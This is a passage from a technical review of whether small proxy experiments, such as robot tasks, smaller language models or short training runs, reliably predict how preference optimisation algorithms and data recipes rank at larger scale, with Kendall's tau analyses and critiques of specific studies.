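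The evolved losses themselves did not transfer well. Those that amounted to CPO performed about as well as CPO, and those with a learned $g$ performed poorly. Alfano and colleagues suspect that these overfitted to the robot. The robot data cover most of what Ant can do, so pushing hard on every pair is fairly safe there, but a few thousand responses cover very little of what a language model can write. The search also shaped the learned functions only for log-probabilities between about −14 and −8, and they behave erratically outside that range.

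Alfano and colleagues were more optimistic in an earlier version of the paper. They reported that a loss evolved on mixed-quality robot data won 53% of AlpacaEval comparisons against ORPO on a language dataset in which they had replaced half the responses with a weaker model's. On 805 prompts, that is 1.7 standard errors above a tie.

### Does the robot ranking predict the language ranking?

The paper never compares the two rankings directly, but its tables allow it for four older algorithms. Kendall's tau measures the agreement by going through every pair of algorithms. A pair is concordant if the same one leads in both rankings, and discordant otherwise. With $C$ concordant pairs, $D$ discordant pairs and $n$ algorithms,

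$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{n(n-1)/2}$$

On clean robot data, the order from best to worst is SimPO, DPO, CPO, ORPO. For Gemma on Capybara, the order by raw win rate is DPO, CPO, ORPO, SimPO. DPO, CPO and ORPO keep the same order in both rankings, which makes three concordant pairs. SimPO moves from first to last, which makes its three pairs with the others discordant. So $\tau = (3-3)/6 = 0$.

The following table gives the same count for every robot condition. It includes Hopper, a one-legged robot that Alfano and colleagues trained from scratch on 5,120 pairs.

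| Robot condition | Gemma, DPO-Mix | Gemma, Capybara | Mistral, DPO-Mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, clean | 1 | 0 | 0.33 |
| Ant, mixed quality | 0.67 | −0.33 | 0 |
| Ant, 10% or 20% flipped | 0 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Ant, 30% flipped | −0.67 | 0.33 | 0 |
| Hopper, clean or 10% flipped | 0 | −0.33 | 0 |
| Hopper, mixed quality | 0.33 | −0.67 | −0.33 |

The clean Ant ranking exactly matches Gemma's on DPO-Mix, and the 10%-noise ranking exactly matches Gemma's on Capybara, but these matches are weak evidence that the robot is a good proxy. Noisier labels in Capybara might explain the second match, although nobody predicted this beforehand. Four algorithms can be ranked in only 24 orders, and the eight robot conditions produce six of them, so a random language ranking has a one in four chance of exactly matching at least one condition. With three random language rankings, two or more would match about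 16% of the time. Even a single robot condition chosen in advance would match a random ranking once in 24 tries.

Small changes to either ranking would also alter these values. Even with 25 agents, no two neighbours in the clean Ant ranking differ by as much as 1.96 standard errors. On Mistral, SimPO leads ORPO by 0.1 points, or about one prompt in 805. The match on DPO-Mix also depends on SimPO's margin $\gamma$, because at 0 or 1 SimPO falls just below DPO and $\tau$ drops to 0.67.

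The algorithms also rank differently on the two robots. For the five that Alfano and colleagues tested on both, $\tau$ between the clean Ant and clean Hopper rankings is 0. DPO came last on Hopper, perhaps because an untrained robot makes a useless reference model. With 10% of labels flipped, SimPO became very erratic on Ant but scored 1794 on Hopper, close to the best.

TA-MPO's three schedules provide a sharper test because they differ in only one respect. On Ant, $t^2$ scored highest, $t$ second and the S-curve last on clean data, on mixed-quality data and at both reported noise levels. On language, the order was reversed in all three columns, for both raw and length-controlled win rates. Noise doesn't easily explain this, since the S-curve trailed $t^2$ by about 3.6 standard errors on clean robot data and led it by 5 to 8 points on language. A researcher choosing a schedule on Ant would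 have picked $t^2$, which lost to plain DPO in both Gemma comparisons.

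## The same algorithms at several model sizes

A small language model should be a better proxy for a large one than a robot is, since the task, data and losses can stay the same. Two studies tested this directly. Li trained Qwen 2.5 models at four sizes and found that the ranking of algorithms almost reversed between 1.5B and 7B. Gorbatovski and colleagues trained Llama models at two sizes and found that the main difference between algorithms had the same direction at both sizes but was several times smaller on the smaller model.

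### A ranking that almost reversed

Li started from the instruction-tuned versions of Qwen 2.5 and tested every trained model on GSM8K. The strict scores below count an answer only if the final number is right and in the required format. Li used full fine-tuning for models up to 3B and LoRA for the 7B models. The scores for the trained 1.5B models are averages of three runs after the seed fault was corrected.

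| Algorithm | 0.5B (%) | 1.5B (%) | 3B (%) | 7B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 19.56 | 31.16 | 10.69 | 75.82 |
| SFT | 33.97 | 54.36 | 18.35 | 76.42 |
| IPO | 34.50 | 52.24 | not run | 81.35 |
| KTO | 33.81 | 51.15 | 15.31 | 80.21 |
| DPO | 33.97 | 49.08 | 14.44 | 83.85 |
| SimPO | 26.08 | 38.67 | 6.90 | 85.82 |

At 1.5B, the order from best to worst is SFT, IPO, KTO, DPO, SimPO. At 7B, it is SimPO, DPO, IPO, KTO, SFT. Of the ten pairs, only IPO and KTO keep their order, so Kendall's tau is $(1-9)/10 = -0.8$. Li calls this a complete inversion, which would strictly require a tau of −1, but a random shuffle of five algorithms gives −0.8 or lower only 4% of the time. A researcher who chose SFT because it ranked first at 1.5B would have ended up 9.4 points below the best model at 7B.

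The ranking at 0.5B was a less misleading guide to the ranking at 7B, with a tau of −0.3 between them. But four of the five algorithms scored within 0.7 points of each other at 0.5B, and each score has a standard error of about 1.3 points from the choice of problems. The only clear result at 0.5B is that SimPO was worst.

### Right answers in the wrong format

The 3B scores show that formatting, as well as arithmetic, affected the results. Before training, the 3B model often gave the right number but not in the required format. It scored 62.9% with flexible extraction, which takes the last number in a response whatever the format.

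Training lowered the 3B model's flexible score. In the original run, SFT lowered it to 44.3% while raising the strict score to 18.0%. The flexible score was 42.9% after DPO and 40.6% after SimPO. Most of the narrowing between the two scores after SFT came from the fall in the flexible score, although Li describes it as an improvement in format. The 3B ranking is therefore poor evidence about which algorithm improves arithmetic most.

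At 7B, which algorithm ranks first depends on the scoring method. The 1.5B scores in the next table come from the original runs, before the seed correction.

| Algorithm | 1.5B strict (%) | 1.5B flexible (%) | 7B strict (%) | 7B flexible (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 54.66 | 55.57 | 76.42 | 80.29 |
| IPO | 52.39 | 52.31 | 81.35 | 83.09 |
| KTO | 51.71 | 51.18 | 80.21 | 82.49 |
| DPO | 51.18 | 49.81 | 83.85 | 84.99 |
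| SimPO | 43.44 | 43.06 | 85.82 | 80.97 |

Switching from strict to flexible extraction moves SimPO from first place to fourth at 7B and changes tau between 1.5B and 7B from −0.8 to −0.2. Without SFT, the only algorithm here that doesn't learn from preferences, tau is −0.67 for the strict scores and +0.33 for the flexible ones. Under flexible extraction, the four preference algorithms keep the same order from 1.5B to 7B, except that DPO moves from third to first.

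At 7B, SimPO is marked correct on 64 more problems under strict extraction than under flexible extraction. Its responses probably give the correct answer in the required format and then continue with other numbers, which flexible extraction would pick up by mistake. So neither score measures arithmetic alone.

Li attributes the inversion to format. In this explanation, every 7B model can do most of the arithmetic, so the ranking depends on the format, which algorithms without a reference model learn better. That would be useful to someone whose software needs answers in a fixed format. It is much less relevant to open-ended responses, where a judge compares the content of two answers and no format is required.

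Li also trained SFT on different data, using the worked solutions that come with GSM8K, but built the preference pairs from the model's own attempts. Human solutions may help a weak model more than a strong one, which could explain why SFT fell from first to last even if the choice of loss made no difference.

### LoRA, learning rates and missing seeds

The change from full fine-tuning to LoRA at 7B is another possible cause of the inversion. To test this, Li trained the 3B model with LoRA. SFT scored 18.04%, DPO 16.00% and SimPO 6.90%, close to the full fine-tuning results. Li concludes that model size caused the inversion, and that LoRA only made the 7B runs feasible.

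This control is weaker than it looks, partly because the 3B scores depend heavily on format. Two of the three LoRA scores also match the original full fine-tuning scores exactly, with 238 correct answers for SFT and 91 for SimPO. LoRA and full fine-tuning would rarely agree that closely. In the 3B runs that Li lists as repeats with corrected seeds, the seed 42 scores for both DPO and SimPO equal the original scores to the last digit, although the correction should have changed the order of the data. The 3B records need checking before anyone relies on them.

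Even a sound result at 3B would not show whether LoRA matters at 7B, where there is no full fine-tuning run for comparison. Li concedes this but thinks an effect is unlikely.

All the runs used a learning rate of 1e-6 and, by the listed settings, only about 150 updates. LoRA usually needs a considerably higher learning rate than full fine-tuning, so the 7B models, which used LoRA, may have moved much less from their starting point than the smaller ones. That could have favoured SimPO at 7B, because its unusually low β meant that it kept training on pairs the model had already learned. This could make the small models drift a long way, but LoRA may have limited the drift at 7B.

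A LoRA run at 1.5B would be a better control, because strict and flexible scores are nearly equal at that size. Five runs each of SFT and SimPO would take a little over two hours on one H100 and cost about $7 at Li's price, not counting evaluation.

The 7B scores also lack independent repeats. Li planned two seeds per algorithm, but the shuffling fault made the two runs identical, which is why the printed standard deviations are 0.0. SimPO leads DPO by 2.0 points at 7B, which is only about two standard errors even if the choice of problems is the only source of error counted. Variation between training runs could easily account for the rest of the lead.

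Of the nine pairs that changed order, only one, SFT and DPO, differs by more than 4 points at both sizes under both scoring methods (using the three-run averages for strict scores at 1.5B). These two algorithms were trained on different data, so the study contains little firm evidence that model size alone makes two preference algorithms swap places.

### The differences almost disappear on other tests

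Li gave the models trained on GSM8K several other tests. The table shows the spread between the best and worst trained models.

| Test | Model size | Spread (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 1.5B | 19.3 |
| MATH, 5,000 competition problems | 1.5B | 0.54 |
| Average of three general tests | 1.5B | 0.47 |
| GSM8K | 7B | 9.4 |
| Average of three general tests | 7B | 0.71 |

The first row includes an online algorithm, a version of GRPO, which scored 58.0% on GSM8K. On MATH it ranked fourth of five, while SimPO rose from last to second. All five MATH scores lie between 26.5% and 27.0%, and each has a standard error of about 0.6 points, so their order could be entirely due to chance, although Li treats the change in ranking as another inversion.

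The general tests are multiple-choice questions on science and common sense. They score a model by the option to which it assigns the highest probability, so the format of its responses doesn't matter. At 1.5B, no trained model's average differed from the starting model's by more than 0.3 points. Li concludes that the choice of algorithm matters mainly on the task used for training, but 150 small updates may just have changed very little else. In either case, a general benchmark would not have helped to rank these algorithms.

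### Eight tuned algorithms on two sizes of Llama

Gorbatovski and colleagues avoided several of these problems. They tuned the algorithms at each model size and had a judge compare open-ended responses, so answer format could not determine the result. They trained both models, Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.1 8B, on the same SFT and preference data.

Four of their eight algorithms have pairwise losses, which depend only on the difference between the winner's score and the loser's. The other four have pointwise losses, which treat the two scores separately. APO-Zero, NCA and Cal-DPO are pointwise relatives of DPO. The table gives each algorithm's best result on AlpacaEval 2.

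| Algorithm | Type | 3B, length-controlled (%) | 8B, length-controlled (%) | 3B, raw (%) | 8B, raw (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Pairwise | 11.43 | 26.82 | 11.79 | 23.69 |
| IPO | Pairwise | 11.24 | 28.18 | 11.67 | 24.43 |
| SimPO | Pairwise | 10.56 | 27.65 | 11.94 | 25.62 |
| ORPO | Pairwise | 10.67 | 28.25 | 12.23 | 28.59 |
| APO-Zero | Pointwise | 10.36 | 23.15 | 11.22 | 19.03 |
| NCA | Pointwise | 10.33 | 23.21 | 11.02 | 18.67 |
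| Cal-DPO | Pointwise | 10.62 | 23.19 | 10.15 | 18.85 |
| ASFT | Pointwise | 10.63 | 20.82 | 9.21 | 16.34 |

At 3B, the length-controlled win rates span 1.1 points, no more than chance would produce among equally good algorithms. At 8B, they span 7.4 points, and every pairwise algorithm beats every pointwise one. Tau between the rankings at the two sizes is only 0.21.

Raw win rates rank the algorithms much more consistently across model sizes than length-controlled win rates do. Only two of the 28 pairs change order between 3B and 8B, which gives a tau of 0.86. Two unrelated rankings of eight algorithms would agree at least that well about once in 1,150 tries. A researcher with the 3B models could have predicted the 8B order well from raw win rates, but could not have known in advance that they would work better than the length-controlled ones.

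The next table gives the average lead of the pairwise algorithms on four tests. Gorbatovski and colleagues calculated the p-values by comparing the real grouping with all 70 possible splits, so none can be below 0.014.

| Test | Pairwise lead at 3B | p | Pairwise lead at 8B | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled (points) | 0.49 | 0.057 | 5.13 | 0.014 |
| AlpacaEval 2, raw (points) | 1.51 | 0.014 | 7.36 | 0.014 |
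| Arena-Hard (points) | 1.40 | 0.014 | 4.85 | 0.014 |
| MT-Bench (scale of 1 to 10) | 0.01 | 0.443 | 0.25 | 0.014 |

Pairwise algorithms already had an advantage at 3B on two of the four tests. Noise hid the differences between algorithms ranked next to each other, but averaging over four algorithms of each type reduced it enough to show the difference between types. The ranking within a type was less stable across model sizes. On Arena-Hard, SimPO was the worst pairwise algorithm at 3B and the best at 8B.

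The pairwise lead in raw win rate grows from 1.5 points at 3B to 7.4 at 8B partly because the opponent, GPT-4 Turbo, is strong. When a model loses nearly every comparison, even a real improvement adds few wins. The Bradley-Terry model can correct for this by converting a win rate $p$ into a reward difference, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. The lead is then 0.15 at 3B and 0.43 at 8B, so it nearly triples rather than growing fivefold. Testing small models against a weaker opponent, such as their own SFT model, would recover some sensitivity.

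### Do the results hold for other models and tasks?

The two Llama models come from different releases, so size isn't the only difference between them. To check the pattern on another model family, Gorbatovski and colleagues repeated the comparison on Mistral 7B. Every pairwise algorithm again beat every pointwise one on Arena-Hard and on both versions of AlpacaEval 2. SimPO did best on Arena-Hard, and IPO had the highest length-controlled win rate.

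Gorbatovski and colleagues also trained Qwen 2.5 7B and 14B on mathematical reasoning and scored them on six tests with checkable answers. At 14B, all four pairwise algorithms had higher averages than all four pointwise ones. At 7B, SimPO fell below two of the pointwise algorithms. The same 70-split test gives p = 0.043 at 7B, which is some sign of a pairwise advantage there too, although Gorbatovski and colleagues call the two types comparable at that size. Tau between the 7B and 14B rankings is 0.57, and DPO ranks first at both sizes.

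These experiments also cast doubt on SimPO's win in Li's 7B comparison. With tuned settings on a Qwen model of the same size, SimPO had the lowest GSM8K score of the eight algorithms.

Gorbatovski and colleagues provide the cleanest evidence about the two types. They took two further ways of scoring a response, one from AlphaPO and one from a DPO variant called f-DPO, and put each into both a pairwise and a pointwise loss, changing nothing else about the objective. The pairwise version did better every time. From 7B to 14B, its lead grew from 0.2 to 2.4 points with the AlphaPO score and from 0.3 to 0.9 with the f-DPO score.

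How much the type matters also depends on the test. These are the averages of the eight main algorithms for Qwen 14B:

| Test | Pairwise average (%) | Pointwise average (%) | Lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, school arithmetic | 86.7 | 86.4 | 0.3 |
| MATH500, harder competition problems | 54.6 | 50.8 | 3.8 |
| AIME 2024, very hard competition problems | 2.1 | 2.0 | 0.1 |

GSM8K was the only test on which a pointwise algorithm, Cal-DPO, had the highest score. A researcher who used only the easiest or only the hardest test would have missed a difference that is clear on the middle one.

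### Why pairwise losses might do better

Let $r_w$ and $r_l$ be the scores that an algorithm gives to the winner and the loser. For DPO, a response's score is β times its log-ratio. The two types of loss are

$$\ell_{\text{pairwise}} = \phi(r_w - r_l), \qquad \ell_{\text{pointwise}} = \psi_+(r_w) + \psi_-(r_l)$$

Adding the same amount to both scores leaves a pairwise loss unchanged, but it usually changes a pointwise loss. For ASFT, the slope of the loss with respect to such a shift is

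$$\sigma(r_w) + \sigma(r_l) - 1$$

This is zero only when the two scores are equally far from zero on opposite sides.

Suppose the winner scores 3 and the loser 1 on one prompt, and they score 1 and −1 on another. The winner leads by 2 on both prompts, so the pairwise loss $-\log\sigma(r_w - r_l)$ is 0.13 for each. The ASFT loss is 1.36 for the first and 0.63 for the second. ASFT pushes the winner's score up and the loser's down equally hard on the second prompt, but on the first it pushes the loser's score down about 15 times as hard as it pushes the winner's up. This lowers the first prompt's average score, even though the model already ranks the two responses correctly.

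Gorbatovski and colleagues suggest that this extra work uses some of the model's capacity. On an easy task, the model has enough capacity to shift the scores and still learn the ranking, so pointwise losses do as well as pairwise ones. On a very hard task, it has too little capacity to shift the scores, so pointwise losses use none on this work and again do as well. Pairwise losses should do better on tasks in between, where the model can shift the scores but then has too little capacity left to learn the difficult pairs.

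This fits the Llama results if summarising Reddit posts is easy for the 3B model, open-ended requests are hard for it, and the same requests are of intermediate difficulty for the 8B model. But the theory doesn't specify where these boundaries lie, so researchers can't use it to predict the result for a new model. In the first version of the paper, in 2025, Gorbatovski and colleagues proposed a simpler explanation, that a small model lacks the capacity to benefit from pairwise losses. That explanation doesn't predict that the advantage also disappears on easy tasks.

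### A test on very small networks

To test the explanation, Gorbatovski and colleagues built an artificial task for networks with between one and eight hidden units. They replaced each prompt with a random number and gave its two responses random quality scores with an average of zero. For half of the prompts, they then added 0.9 to both scores, which raises the prompt's average without changing which response wins. The network received the prompt and one response's score, and had to give winners a higher output than losers. They repeated each condition 1,000 times.

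Without the bonus, all the losses led to the same accuracy. With it, pointwise and pairwise losses were hard to tell apart at one hidden unit, pairwise losses did clearly better at three, and all the losses performed similarly above four. Pointwise losses also removed more of the difference between prompts, as the theory predicts.

The match with the language models is suggestive, but the one-unit network is a poor stand-in for a model facing a task that is too hard. Its inputs already include each response's quality score, so a single unit that passes the score through would rank every pair correctly. If such a network ranks badly, training must have failed, because the network has enough capacity for the task.

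Gorbatovski and colleagues also measured how much of the variation in the trained language models' scores lay between prompts. Pairwise algorithms preserved more of this between-prompt variation at 8B, but results were mixed at 3B. This supports the claim that pointwise losses change a prompt's average score, but not the claim that this change is why they do worse.

### Above 14 billion parameters

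Public comparisons above 14B cover few algorithms or have few repeats. In Sun and colleagues' simulation with a gold reward, two of the ten pairs of offline algorithms changed order between 8B and 70B on the user prompts, giving a Kendall's tau of 0.6. DPO overtook SimPO and the squared-error loss overtook KTO, but both changes are uncertain because each algorithm was run only once at 70B.

*Apertus* (2025), from a Swiss project that develops fully open language models, compares DPO with QRPO, which learns from the size of a reward instead of only from which response won. It reports similar results for the two at 8B but better results for QRPO at 70B, which is why the project chose QRPO.

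The project's next models, described in *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026), used DPO again, but with a different final recipe for each size. The team trained the 8B model on online preference pairs, then trained it to follow the project's published principles. It trained the 70B model on both offline and online pairs and skipped the principles stage.

### Inversion, compression and floors

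Results from a small model can be misleading in three ways. This table illustrates them with invented numbers for algorithm A's true lead over algorithm B.

| Failure | Lead on the small model | Lead on the large model | Effect of more runs and prompts on the small model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inversion | +3 | −3 | More confidence in the wrong algorithm |
| Compression | +1 | +5 | A in the end proves better |
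| Floor | 0 | +5 | No useful information |

An inversion is the most harmful of these, but noise also produces many false inversions. Suppose the true lead is the same at both sizes, and let $q$ be the probability that one experiment ranks the better algorithm first. Two independent experiments then give opposite rankings with probability $2q(1-q)$. If the true lead equals one standard error, $q$ is 0.84 and this happens 27% of the time. To establish an inversion, a researcher needs clear leads in opposite directions at the two sizes.

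A change of model family can also look like an effect of size. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) compared six algorithms on two 3B models. PPO had the highest score on SmolLM and SimPO the lowest, but on Llama 3.2 SimPO was first and PPO fifth. Tau between the two rankings is −0.53, although the models are the same size. Most of the gaps are small, but ORPO fell from 4.7 out of 10 on SmolLM to 2.1 on Llama, which looks like a failed run or an unsuitable setting. *Offline Preference Optimization via Maximum Marginal Likelihood Estimation* (2025) covers models from 135 million to 8 billion parameters and tunes the hyperparameters at each size, but its two smallest models are from the SmolLM family and its two largest from Llama, so family and size change together.

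When a smaller model only compresses the gaps between algorithms, their ranking stays the same, but the gaps take more prompts to detect. In raw win rates, the pairwise lead on Llama was about a fifth as large at 3B as at 8B. Detecting it with the same confidence would take about 14 times as many prompts at 3B, after allowing for the smaller variance of low win rates. The extra prompts can cancel much of the saving from a smaller model, especially if the judge is expensive.

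A floor occurs when the small model can't do the task well enough for the algorithms to make a difference. Online algorithms are especially vulnerable because they learn from the model's own responses. Li's version of GRPO generated four answers to each problem and learned by comparing them. If a model solves 20% of problems, as the 0.5B model did before training, at least 42% of its groups of four will contain no correct answer, and it will learn nothing from those groups. For the 1.5B model, which started at 31%, the figure is at least 22%. The online algorithm scored slightly below DPO at 0.5B but 8.9 points above it at 1.5B.

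To check for a floor, a researcher can compare the best trained models with the starting model on the chosen test. If none is clearly better than the starting model, the ranking of the algorithms means little. Parameter count alone does not reliably predict whether a model will improve. *Unified Preference Optimization* (2024) compared algorithms on models from 1.4B to 13B but left out Pythia-12B, because earlier work had found that it performed poorly with many algorithms despite its size.

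## What other parts of model training show about small proxies

Few studies have tested whether a small preference optimisation experiment predicts a large one. Researchers have tested small proxies more thoroughly for choosing the text used in pretraining, the first stage of training, and for reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Some of the lessons apply to preference optimisation, but others would be misleading if copied directly.

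### Ranking pretraining data with a small model

A data recipe is a way of choosing, filtering and mixing text for pretraining. Developers often train a small model on each candidate recipe with identical hyperparameters, then use the winning recipe for the large model. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, compared 23 recipes and found that the winner can depend on the learning rate. For example, they trained GPT-2 models with 125 million parameters (125M) on DCLM, a public collection of web text, and on a version of it with stricter removal of repeated text. DCLM did better at one common learning rate, and the stricter version did better at a slightly higher one.

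They explain this by looking at a single training step. Let $g$ be the gradient of the training loss, $g_{\text{val}}$ the gradient of the loss on validation text, $H$ the matrix that describes how the validation loss curves, and $\eta$ the learning rate. One step changes the validation loss by about

$$\Delta\ell_{\text{val}} \approx -\eta\, g_{\text{val}}\cdot g + \frac{\eta^2}{2}\, g^\top H g$$

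The first term measures how well the training data move the model towards lower validation loss. The second is the loss added by overshooting, which grows with the square of the learning rate. Suppose recipe A has an alignment $g_{\text{val}}\cdot g$ of 1 and a curvature $g^\top H g$ of 10, and recipe B has an alignment of 0.8 and a curvature of 4.

| Learning rate | Change in loss, recipe A | Change in loss, recipe B | Better recipe |
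|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | −0.0095 | −0.0078 | A |
| 0.1 | −0.050 | −0.060 | B |
| Each recipe's own best rate | −0.050 | −0.080 | B |

The last row is the comparison that matters in practice, because a company will tune its large model's hyperparameters for whichever dataset it chooses. Wang and colleagues therefore define the best dataset as the one with the lowest validation loss after tuning, $\arg\min_i \min_\lambda \ell_{\text{val}}(D_i;\lambda)$, where $D_i$ is a dataset and $\lambda$ a set of hyperparameters. Comparing datasets with the same fixed hyperparameters can favour whichever dataset happens to suit those hyperparameters.

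Tuning the small model separately for every recipe would take many runs, so Wang and colleagues suggest training it with a learning rate 10 to 100 times lower than usual. The overshooting term then almost disappears, and the ranking depends on alignment, which they found to be fairly consistent across model sizes. The one-step calculation doesn't prove that this ranking matches the tuned one. In the example above, A ranks higher at a very low rate, although B is better after tuning. The support for the method comes from a theorem about random-feature models, which are simple networks in which only the output layer is trained, and from experiments with real language models.

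The experiments support it well. Wang and colleagues trained three kinds of small model and compared how they ranked the recipes with the ranking from a larger GPT-2 model tuned for each recipe. The rank correlation was below 0.75 at standard learning rates and above 0.92 at low ones. At standard rates, choosing from the small model's top recipes could give a validation loss more than 0.25 higher than the best recipe's.

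The remedy would fail for comparing DPO with IPO because it would remove the difference that the experiment should measure. Both losses depend only on $h$, the difference of the two log-ratios, which starts at zero. If $\phi(h)$ is the loss for one pair, its first gradient is $\phi'(0)\nabla h$. DPO and IPO therefore begin by pushing the model in the same direction, and Adam largely cancels the difference in gradient size. With a very low learning rate, $h$ stays near zero and the two algorithms produce almost the same model.

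A low learning rate looks more promising for comparing preference datasets under a single algorithm. Yeh and Li used one learning rate for all their cleaned and uncleaned datasets, so their rankings could have the weakness that Wang and colleagues describe. But the evidence that a low learning rate helps comes only from pretraining with one pass through the data.

### How often the small model is right

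In *DataDecide*, the largest public test of small proxies, Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) trained 1,050 models on 25 datasets, at 14 sizes from 4M to 1B parameters and with three seeds. For each of the 300 pairs of datasets, they checked whether the dataset that gave better small models also gave the better 1B model. The share of pairs where it did is the decision accuracy, which equals $(1+\tau)/2$ when there are no ties, where $\tau$ is Kendall's tau.

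Models with 150M parameters picked correctly in about 80% of pairs, which corresponds to a tau of 0.6. By the same measure, Li's ranking at 1.5B was right for about 10% of the pairs at 7B. A 150M model needs about 2% of the compute of a 1B model, because the amount of training text also shrank with model size. Decision accuracy rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of compute, so each further gain of the same size took more compute.

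The 80% is an average over easy and difficult choices. Two datasets that differ greatly in quality are easy to rank, but a proxy may do little better than chance at ranking two good ones. The standard deviation between 1B runs was as high as 2 points for some datasets, which limits how well any proxy can predict the order of datasets of similar quality. Wang and colleagues also point out that *DataDecide* didn't tune hyperparameters for each dataset, even at 1B, so the 80% measures agreement between two rankings made without that tuning.

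Magnusson and colleagues also tried eight ways of fitting a curve through results at several small sizes and extrapolating it to 1B. None of them led to better decisions than ranking the datasets at a single size with the same compute, even though the curves for different datasets often appeared to cross. Extrapolation can in principle predict that one dataset will overtake another, which a single-size ranking can't do.

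### Measuring progress before the answers are right

Small models often fail at a task completely, which hides real differences between them. Suppose a problem has one acceptable solution of 100 tokens. A model that gives each correct token a probability of 0.90 will produce the whole solution about 3 times in 100,000. A second model, with a probability of 0.92 per token, will succeed about 24 times in 100,000. On a test of 1,000 such problems, both models will probably score zero, although the second is nine times as likely to solve each one. The negative log-likelihood of the solution, the sum of $-\log p$ over its tokens, shows the difference because it is 10.5 for the first model and 8.3 for the second.

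The solution used for this measurement also matters. Koh, Suk and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting LLM Reasoning Performance with Small Proxy Model*, found that a 1B model's accuracy on competition mathematics was noisy and tended to fall as pretraining continued, while larger models improved steadily. They replaced accuracy with the likelihood of a worked solution written by a much stronger model. A small model can predict this solution better than many benchmark answers because its continuous prose is closer to pretraining text. They also weighted each token according to the stronger model's confidence in it, so that reasoning steps count for more than formatting.

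This measure ranked *DataDecide*'s 25 datasets with 80.8% decision accuracy using models with fewer than 100M parameters. It needed 100 to 733 times less compute than the best alternative measure to reach the same decision accuracy. However, this comparison used only two sets of multiple-choice questions, on science and common sense, because scores on harder tests were too noisy even for the 1.2B target model.

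Koh and colleagues used harder tests to compare a 1B model with 13B and 32B models, and on average their measure was the most strongly related to the larger models' scores. All the models learned from one dataset, and each point on a curve represented a different amount of training. Two models that improve with more training will have related scores, so this is weaker evidence that the measure can be used to choose between training methods.

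### The signal-to-noise ratio of a test

A researcher also needs to know which tests can separate the candidates at all. Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, propose a simple measure. For a set of models with scores $m_j$ and average score $\bar m$, the signal is the gap between the best and worst relative to the average:

$$\text{signal} = \frac{\max_{j,k}|m_j - m_k|}{\bar m}$$

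The noise is the standard deviation of a single model's score over its last few checkpoints, again divided by the average. Neither quantity alone predicted decision accuracy, but their ratio correlated with it at 0.79 across tests.

Heineman and colleagues also calculated the ratio for bits per byte, a likelihood measure equal to the number of bits needed to encode the right answer divided by the answer's length in bytes. The decision accuracies below come from using 150M models to predict the ranking of 1B models.

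| Test | Ratio, usual score | Ratio, bits per byte | Decision accuracy, usual score (%) | Decision accuracy, bits per byte (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, school arithmetic | 1.2 | 7.0 | 46.0 | 76.7 |
| MBPP, short Python programs | 2.0 | 41.8 | 68.3 | 95.3 |
| HellaSwag, choosing how a passage continues | 11.8 | 14.9 | 74.3 | 95.3 |
| MMLU, exam questions | 9.8 | 35.9 | 89.0 | 92.0 |
| PIQA, physical common sense | 4.2 | 8.8 | 73.3 | 72.7 |

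The improvement on GSM8K is less useful than it looks. Heineman and colleagues define decision accuracy with the same measure at both sizes, so the 76.7% shows that likelihood at 150M predicts likelihood at 1B. Magnusson and colleagues used the small models' likelihoods to predict the 1B models' actual accuracy, and did little better than chance on mathematics but reached about 80% on programming.

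Removing questions can improve a test. A subset of 16 of MMLU's 57 subjects, all with high ratios, had a better overall ratio than the full set and raised decision accuracy by 2.6 points. Of the 20 subjects in which at least 5% of questions contain errors, half were among the 20 with the lowest ratios. Averaging the scores of each model's last few checkpoints also raised decision accuracy for the average of 30 tests, from 68.9% to 71.3%.

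The definition of signal works less well for preference optimisation, because a single failed algorithm can determine the result. In Li's comparison of 20 algorithms, the best and worst averages were 15.7 points apart, and DPO's standard deviation between runs was 2.3 points. The ratio is about 7, but it falls to about 3.6 without SimPO and AlphaPO. The standard deviation of the averages would be a better measure of signal here.

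Noise between the checkpoints of a single run is an attractive proxy for noise between runs because measuring it needs no extra training runs. When Heineman and colleagues trained 20 models with different initial weights or data orders, the tests with more noise between checkpoints also had more noise between runs. In preference optimisation, though, the learning rate often falls to zero by the end of a short run. The last few checkpoints are then nearly identical, so their spread is little help in predicting what another seed would give.

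Likelihood is a risky measure for comparing preference optimisation algorithms because they act on it directly. The imitation terms in ORPO and CPO raise the likelihood of good responses, whereas DPO can lower the likelihood of both responses in a pair and still improve what the model writes. A likelihood test would therefore tend to favour ORPO and CPO even if their responses were no better.

A reward model offers a safer continuous score, since it grades what each model writes. A researcher can average the difference in reward between two models' responses instead of counting how often one model's response has the higher reward. If the differences follow a normal distribution and the models are close, counting wins takes about 57% more prompts for the same precision. The average can also detect an improvement in a weak model that still loses nearly every comparison, although any bias in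 the reward model remains.

### Extrapolating reinforcement learning curves

A proxy can also be the first part of a longer run. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours testing this with models that learned to solve problems with checkable answers. They described the share of held-out problems solved after an amount of compute $C$ with the curve

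$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

$R_0$ is the starting pass rate and $A$ is the ceiling the curve approaches. $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute at which the model has made half its total gain, and $B$ controls how steeply the curve rises.

In their longest test, Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of an 8B model's training. It predicted a ceiling of 0.645, and the model followed the predicted path up to 100,000 GPU-hours. Choosing the right type of curve was essential, because a power law (the usual choice for pretraining) fitted to nearly the same data predicted that the model would eventually solve every problem.

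A recipe can perform better early in training and still have a lower performance ceiling. In one comparison, they raised the maximum response length from about 14,000 tokens to 32,000. Shorter responses take less compute, so the model gets more updates per GPU-hour, but the shorter limit probably leaves too little room to solve some difficult problems. The table uses the published parameters of both curves and assumes each model starts with a pass rate of 0.40.

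| GPU-hours | Pass rate, shorter limit | Pass rate, longer limit |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 0.55 | 0.43 |
| 16,000 | 0.60 | 0.56 |
| 50,000 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| 100,000 | 0.61 | 0.64 |
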